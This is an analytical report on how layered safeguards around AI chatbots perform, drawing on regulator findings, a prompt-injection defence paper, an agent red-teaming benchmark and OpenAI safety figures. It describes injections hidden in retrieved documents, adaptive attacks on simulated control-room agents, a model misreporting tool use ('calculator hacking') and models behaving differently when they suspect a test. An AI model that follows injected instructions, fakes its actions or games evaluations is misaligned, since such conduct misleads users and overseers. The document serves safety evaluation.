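Writing about an earlier OpenAI red-teaming challenge, Tech Policy Press asked companies to disclose whether their findings led to "meaningful changes or merely documentation". Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, was able to demand answers. On 16 October 2025 it sent legal notices to the companies behind Character.AI, Chai, Nomi and Chub AI, asking how they had protected children between July and September. The notices are enforceable through civil penalties. eSafety published its findings on 24 March 2026, according to MLex's *AI chatbots fail to protect children from online harm, Australian regulator says* (2026).

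The percentages in the table are shares of the models each service used, and they may not add up to 100 because of rounding.

| | Character.AI | Chai | Nomi | Chub AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own models | 33% | 44% | 17% | None |
| Unmodified commercial models | None | 22% | 67% | None |
| Fine-tuned commercial models | 52% | 33% | None | None |
| Models fine-tuned and shared by the public | 15% | None | 17% | 100% |
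| Staff responsible for safety | 37 | 6.5 | None dedicated | None dedicated |
| Red-teamed every model | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Repairs after red teaming | Retrained and added classifiers, trained models further, updated policies | Retrained classifiers, improved screening of messages | Changed system prompts, held back models that failed self-harm tests | None |

The staffing figures are not quite comparable. Character.AI's figure of 37 included 11 contracted moderators and five engineers who spent at least half their time on safety. Chai counted engineers who spent up to 40% of their time on it. Nomi had seven employees in total and said they shared the work.

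Some answers went unchecked even when a company red teamed all its models. Chai tested all its models before release and regularly afterwards, but a partner hosted one of them and checked only users' messages. Chub AI checked no answers and relied on choosing models that it thought unlikely to produce adult content. Nomi did not screen users' messages for self-harm or pornography on half its models, including its own. eSafety's page gives conflicting figures for Nomi's output checks. The main text implies that Nomi checked answers for self-harm on 83% of its models and for pornography on 67%, while the notes to the graph give 17% and 33%.

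Using several models multiplies the testing a company needs to do, because each model was trained differently and may fail on different questions. eSafety withheld the number of models, but its percentages are consistent with nine at Chai, nine at Chub AI, six at Nomi and 27 at Character.AI, or multiples of these. A company that runs 500 test conversations five times on each of nine models has 22,500 results to score. If it offers each model with both adult and teenage settings, it has 45,000. It then needs to repeat some of these tests after every fix and whenever an outside supplier updates a model.

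The choice of fix also affects this workload. Further training fixes only one of the nine models, whereas a better classifier on users' messages can protect all of them. Each model still needs retesting, because one model may refuse a message that gets past the classifier while another gives a harmful answer. eSafety considers it best practice to red team every model but accepts that some companies lack the skills, money or staff to do so. Those companies could use fewer models.

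After the period that the notices covered, the companies made further changes:

- Character.AI introduced age checks in Australia in early 2026, besides ending open-ended chat for under-18s. It was also developing a way to detect distress from the tone of a conversation.
- Chai stopped offering free chat in Australia by 8 March 2026, so users there need a paid subscription. It improved its system for user reports and began redirecting messages about self-harm and child sexual abuse to its refusal model.
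- Nomi added a hidden, permanent instruction that tells each companion to reject child sexual abuse material and the encouragement of self-harm. It also reported better detection of both and promised further age checks.
- Chub AI blocked Australian users altogether.

Several of these changes restrict who can use the service without changing the models. They protect excluded children even from undiscovered faults, but do nothing for the users who remain. Chai's subscription is a weak age check, since a teenager may have a way to pay. Nomi's hidden instruction is meant to change how the models respond, but it works only if they follow it.

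The regulator's influence is also less certain than its announcement suggests. eSafety listed Chub AI's withdrawal among the improvements since the companies received their notices, but its full report dates the withdrawal to 1 October, 15 days before it sent the notices. Earlier contact with the regulator may have prompted the withdrawal. The companies that stayed now face a stronger threat under Australia's safety codes, with penalties of up to A$49.5 million for breaching a direction to comply.

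All of these answers come from the companies, and eSafety neither tested their claims nor judged how well their tools worked. The companies could have supplied little evidence of that themselves. Chub AI had no error rates, and Nomi no longer recorded them for some of its tools and did not know them for others. Chai described its error rates only as high, medium or low. Character.AI said it measured its classifiers in other ways that did not translate into an error rate. It had the most safety staff and tested every model, and it confirmed 5,333 user reports of pornography, child sexual abuse material or self-harm material in those three months, compared with 540 at Chai. Character.AI has far more users, so the difference doesn't show that its fixes worked less well.

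## How much the layers reduce harmful output when used together

To work out how often harmful answers get past all the safeguards in its chatbot, a company needs to know both the error rate of each safeguard and how often the safeguards fail on the same requests.

The pharmacy chain's chatbot has an answering model, an input check and an output check. Let *M* mean that the model would comply with a harmful request, *I* that the input check misses the request, and *O* that the output check misses the answer. The customer receives a harmful answer only if all three happen:

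P(harmful answer) = P(*M*) × P(*I* | *M*) × P(*O* | *M*, *I*)

The vertical bar means "given that", so the second term is the input check's miss rate on harmful requests that the model would comply with. This rate may differ from the check's miss rate on harmful requests in general.

If a chatbot receives 1,000 harmful requests a day, the model complies with 10% of them, the input and output checks each miss 20%, and the failures are independent, then 0.4% of the requests succeed, or 4 a day. But a request disguised well enough to get past the model may also get past the checks. If the input check misses 50% of the requests that get past the model, and the output check misses 80% of the resulting harmful answers, 4% succeed, or 40 a day.

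Testing the input check alone might not reveal this problem. A check that misses half of the requests that defeat the model would still miss only 20% overall if it missed about 17% of the others. To find the problem, the chain would have to measure the check on just the requests that its model complied with.

False positives also add up. Two checks that each block 0.5% of harmless messages will together block about 1% if they are independent, but only 0.5% if they always block the same messages. A second check that closely resembles the first therefore annoys few more customers, but it probably stops few more harmful requests.

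### Three layers around a customer-support chatbot

*A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of every combination of three layers on a simulated customer-support chatbot that retrieves documents. Some of the prompt injections were in the user's message and others were hidden in the documents. On the pharmacy's site, a hostile instruction in a product review could affect every customer whose question led the chatbot to retrieve that review.

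The first layer screens the user's message for known attack patterns and scores it with a small classifier. The second layer scans the retrieved documents, labels each part of the model's input by source, and tells the model that the company's instructions take priority over documents and users. The third layer checks the answer for harmful content, leaks of the system prompt, and signs that the chatbot has abandoned its role.

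The test used 284 attacks and 224 harmless questions on three models that are now old: GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The table gives averages across the models. The "expected" column is calculated from the single-layer results, assuming that each layer stops the same proportion of attacks in combination as it does alone.

| Layers in use | Attacks that succeeded | Expected if independent | Harmless questions blocked |
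|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | | 0% |
| Input screening | 44.2% | | 5.1% |
| Source labels | 51.8% | | 1.3% |
| Output audit | 38.6% | | 6.7% |
| Input screening and source labels | 31.5% | 32.1% | 5.8% |
| Input screening and output audit | 26.7% | 23.9% | 6.9% |
| Source labels and output audit | 22.4% | 28.0% | 7.4% |
| All three | 11.3% | 17.3% | 4.8% |

Each added layer reduced attack success in every combination, and all three together reduced it more than expected if the layers failed independently. One likely reason is that the layers inspect different things. Input screening doesn't cover the retrieved documents, which carried 100 of the 284 attacks, but the other two layers can act on those attacks. Input screening and the output audit did slightly worse together than expected, perhaps because both use the same small language model to represent the meaning of text.

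Ahmed and colleagues write that the combined effect of the layers exceeds the sum of their individual contributions, but their own figures show that it was smaller. Used separately, the layers reduced attack success by 27.2, 19.6 and 32.8 percentage points, which add up to 79.6, while the full system reduced it by 60.1. A reduction of 79.6 points was impossible, because only 71.4% of the attacks worked in the first place.

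The false positive rate is also hard to believe. The full system blocked 4.8% of harmless questions, slightly fewer than input screening did alone, even though later layers cannot unblock a question that the first layer has blocked. Ahmed and colleagues explain that the source labels stop injections before they reach the output audit, but harmless questions contain no injections. If the three layers' false positives were independent, the full system would block about 12.6% of harmless questions. A deployer would be wiser to plan for a rate closer to that until it has tested its own system.

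The paper has other inconsistencies. It explains where only 2,240 of the 2,840 attacks in its dataset came from. It also describes 5 of the 32 attacks that got past the full system as injections spread over several messages, although it says every test was a single message.

The input classifier was trained on attacks from the same collection as the test, including reworded versions, so the 11.3% figure may well be too low for new attacks. The detector that Akinrele and Gowda tested did far worse on unfamiliar attacks than on familiar ones, and unfamiliar wording was also the most common reason attacks got past this system. The general finding that checks can greatly reduce attack success is better supported, because Anthropic's classifiers also greatly reduced it in the company's 2025 tests.

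### The same guardrails around different models

A set of safeguards that works with one model may do little for another. In *NRT-Bench*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) put ten guardrails around teams of AI agents in a simulated nuclear control room. These agents operate equipment, so they differ greatly from a consumer chatbot. An attack succeeds if the simulated plant loses a critical safety function, so nobody has to judge whether an answer was harmful.

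Each team had five agents with different jobs, all running on the same model. Attacking software sent up to ten messages per session and adjusted each one based on the effects of the last. The guardrails included checks on who had sent a message, a second approval for important actions and a lock on forbidden alarms. In half of the configurations, one agent acted as a safety adviser.

The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded without and with the guardrails. Nearly every percentage comes from 72 sessions.

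| Plant at the start | Safety adviser | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Yes | 18.1% → 1.4% | 33.3% → 43.1% |
| Normal | No | 26.4% → 20.8% | 38.2% → 33.3% |
| Accident | Yes | 40.3% → 29.2% | 33.3% → 33.3% |
| Accident | No | 23.6% → 29.2% | 40.8% → 44.4% |
| All configurations | | 27.1% → 20.2% | 36.4% → 38.5% |

In the first row, the guardrails reduced attack success by 16.7 percentage points for GPT-5.4-mini (from 13 sessions to 1) and raised it by 9.8 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 (from 24 sessions to 31). The fall is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but the rise could easily be, because a gap of that size would appear more than one time in five even if the guardrails had no effect. Across all configurations, the increase for Claude Haiku 4.5 is 2.1 points. The results are therefore better evidence that the guardrails failed to help this model than that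 they harmed it.

The attacking software also generated new messages for each model, so the attacks on the two models were not identical. Lee and colleagues ran each configuration with a single random seed and caution that the largest effects need to be replicated.

The guardrails worked less well with Claude Haiku 4.5, possibly because it often wrote in ordinary prose, while the guardrails looked for structured requests to act. As the safety adviser, Claude Haiku 4.5 approved many requests from people who falsely claimed authority, whereas GPT-5.4-mini vetoed such requests. An adviser that runs on the same model as the agents it advises may share their weaknesses, but the GPT-5.4-mini adviser still helped a great deal when the guardrails were on and the plant started normally.

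Lee and colleagues replayed 149 recorded sessions against four models from different companies. Each model failed in between 8.7% and 12.1% of the sessions. At least one model failed in 50 sessions, and all four failed in none, which they describe as nearly disjoint failures. These counts are roughly what we would expect if the models failed independently at those rates, which would give about 55 sessions where at least one model failed and almost certainly none where all four did.

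The low overlap between the models' failures is still encouraging for a deployer that wants to build its checks on a different company's model from the one that answers. But each model ran each session only once and might fail on different sessions if run again, so randomness could explain part of the low overlap. Requiring several models to agree before an answer is sent would also block any harmless request that even one of them wrongly refuses.

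Determined attackers who adapt to a defence succeed much more often than fixed test sets suggest. In *NRT-Bench*, GPT-5.4-mini failed in 23.7% of sessions against the live attacker and 11.4% of replayed sessions. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed more often than GPT-5.4-mini against the live attacker (37.5%) but less often in the replayed sessions (8.7%), although the replayed sessions were a selected set.

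### OpenAI's figures for sensitive conversations

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, to better support distressed users. The company also rerouted some sensitive conversations, expanded access to crisis hotlines and added reminders to take breaks. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that answers falling short of the company's standards became 65% to 80% less common.

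| Subject | Live traffic: fall in substandard answers | Clinicians: fall in undesired answers | Automated test: answers that met the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 39% | 27% → 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | About 80% | 42% | 50% → 97% |

The columns use different baselines. The figures for live traffic and the automated test compare the update with the 15 August version of GPT-5, while the clinicians compared it with GPT-4o, an older model.

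The clinicians' ratings are the most persuasive because they don't depend on an automated judge. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 answers to difficult conversations. They belonged to a network OpenAI had assembled, whose members also advised the company and wrote ideal answers for it. The reviewers agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of answers, so their ratings are a somewhat uncertain standard.

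Language models graded the automated tests, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. A model's score on questions chosen because it failed them will tend to rise after almost any change, so some of the increase from 27% to 92% probably comes from this selection. The addendum describes the measure as the share of answers without disallowed content, a lower standard than fully desirable behaviour.

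The figures for live traffic come closest to showing what users received, but OpenAI doesn't report how many conversations it examined, who or what graded them, or how common substandard answers were before the update. A 65% fall could be from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, or 5,000 in every 10 million. Substandard answers to those 5,000 messages would fall from 500 to 175 at the higher starting rate and from 50 to about 18 at the lower one.

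"Substandard" can also cover both awkward replies and dangerous ones. If the update mainly removed awkward replies, dangerous replies fell by less than 65%. The figures also don't separate the new model's effect from that of the other safeguards, or show how often ChatGPT treated people as distressed when they were not.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes a further safeguard. A separate model writes short notes, called safety summaries, about signs of danger in a user's earlier conversations, and ChatGPT can draw on them if a serious concern arises. In OpenAI's internal tests on difficult cases, performance within long conversations improved by 50% on suicide and self-harm and by 16% on harm to others. Across separate conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, the improvements were 39% and 52% respectively.

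OpenAI gives no starting rates here either. If 50% means a relative rise in the share of safe answers, ChatGPT previously answered safely in at most two-thirds of these deliberately hard conversations, because the share can't now exceed 100%. Seven months earlier, the October report had put its reliability above 95% in another set of difficult long conversations. The two sets presumably differ in difficulty, which makes it hard to judge progress from one announcement to the next.

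OpenAI also compared ordinary conversations with and without the summaries and found no meaningful difference in which answers users preferred, which suggests that this layer doesn't make ordinary answers noticeably worse. But the safety results combine the summaries with new training, so they don't show how much the summaries alone improve safety.

### How well tests predict live behaviour

OpenAI's research gives a reason to be careful with scores on difficult cases. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), tried to forecast how often new models would misbehave in ChatGPT. They took real conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user message and had the new model write the next answer. An automated grader counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including sexual content and deception about tool use. After release,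 the researchers compared the forecasts with live traffic. In total, they analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

The simulation correctly predicted whether misbehaviour would become more or less common in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's usual tests, which use real prompts that had previously caused failures, were right in 7 of the 13, about as often as guessing would be, though 13 cases is a small sample. The October 2025 scores came from a similar kind of test, so they are weak evidence of how the rate of bad answers changed for users.

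Most of the simulation's forecasts were within two to five times the real rate, but one for GPT-5.4 was much too low. It concerned a fault called calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real rate was 35.2. For GPT-5.4 as a whole, the forecasts were not clearly more accurate than assuming that nothing would change. Williams and colleagues attribute the largest errors mainly to differences between the simulated software and the real product, which may be possible to fix.

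They also found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more while a single model was in use than between one model and the next. Changes to the system prompt may explain part of this. A before-and-after comparison of live traffic, such as OpenAI's from October 2025, can therefore reflect new instructions or different users as well as better safeguards. It is unclear how much of a 65% fall these other changes could explain.

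Tests may also mislead because models can recognise them. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to identify tests from transcripts, it correctly labelled at least 98.9% of those from each ordinary test suite. It also labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. The ordinary tests looked little like customer chats, since they were mostly coding tasks, exam questions and attempts to catch a model scheming or cheating. However, a model that can identify a test when asked may not behave differently during one.

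There is some evidence that models behave differently in tests than in use. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) found that 37 open-weight models refused outright 5.8 percentage points less often when requests were framed as hypothetical. They conclude that good behaviour in tests overstates safety in use, but the models may have refused less simply because hypothetical questions seemed less dangerous.

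In *SayDo* (2026), a test of models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous tasks where its reasoning showed that it suspected a test and 39% of those where it did not. The tasks that aroused suspicion may also have been more obviously hazardous, and *SayDo* finds that suspicion had no systematic influence on outcomes. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), which tests coding agents, points out that suspecting a test could also make a model take more risks, if it thinks the test is about finishing the task.

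### The missing comparison

A company would have to compare the same product with and without a layer, for the same users, to find out what that layer contributes. None of the production figures above comes from such a comparison. Transluce's evaluation compared models, and Microsoft measured the gains it reported from its repair cycle by comparing trained models with untrained ones.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes many of ChatGPT's layers, including safety training, classifiers, blocklists, human reviewers and account bans, but gives no figures for how much harm any of them prevents. OpenAI has since announced plans for regular community safety reports, which could include such figures.

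A company could test its layers together by replaying recorded conversations, with the users' permission, and comparing the results with each layer on and off. That would avoid switching off crisis safeguards for half of its distressed users. Three layers give eight combinations to test, including one with no layers. Williams and colleagues did something similar with whole models, and outsiders can do some of it too. Using WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, the researchers correctly predicted which of two models would do better about 64% of the time. OpenAI cautions that people now use AI differently, so old conversations may not bring out the same failures.

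The pharmacy chain would need its own recordings in any case, because the OpenAI study left out conversations that reached its models through the API. Harmful requests would be hard to find, since a random sample of 10,000 messages would contain only about 10. Staff could read the messages flagged by a very sensitive classifier, but they would also have to read some random messages to discover requests that all the chain's classifiers miss. Williams and colleagues suggest a similar approach for rare failures, in which researchers sample risky conversations more heavily and then correct for the oversampling.

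Replaying one answer at a time also can't show how a customer would have reacted to a different answer. It could miss the gradual drift that made Kumma's long conversations so bad, unless the chain also ran some complete conversations with testers.

Even so, the comparison could change which safeguards the chain runs. If they fail together as in the second calculation above, 50 harmful answers a day get past the model and the input check, and the output check stops only 10 of them. If that check also blocks 0.5% of harmless answers, it stops nearly 500 harmless answers for every harmful one. The chain might then do better to replace the output check with one that compares doses with the leaflet.
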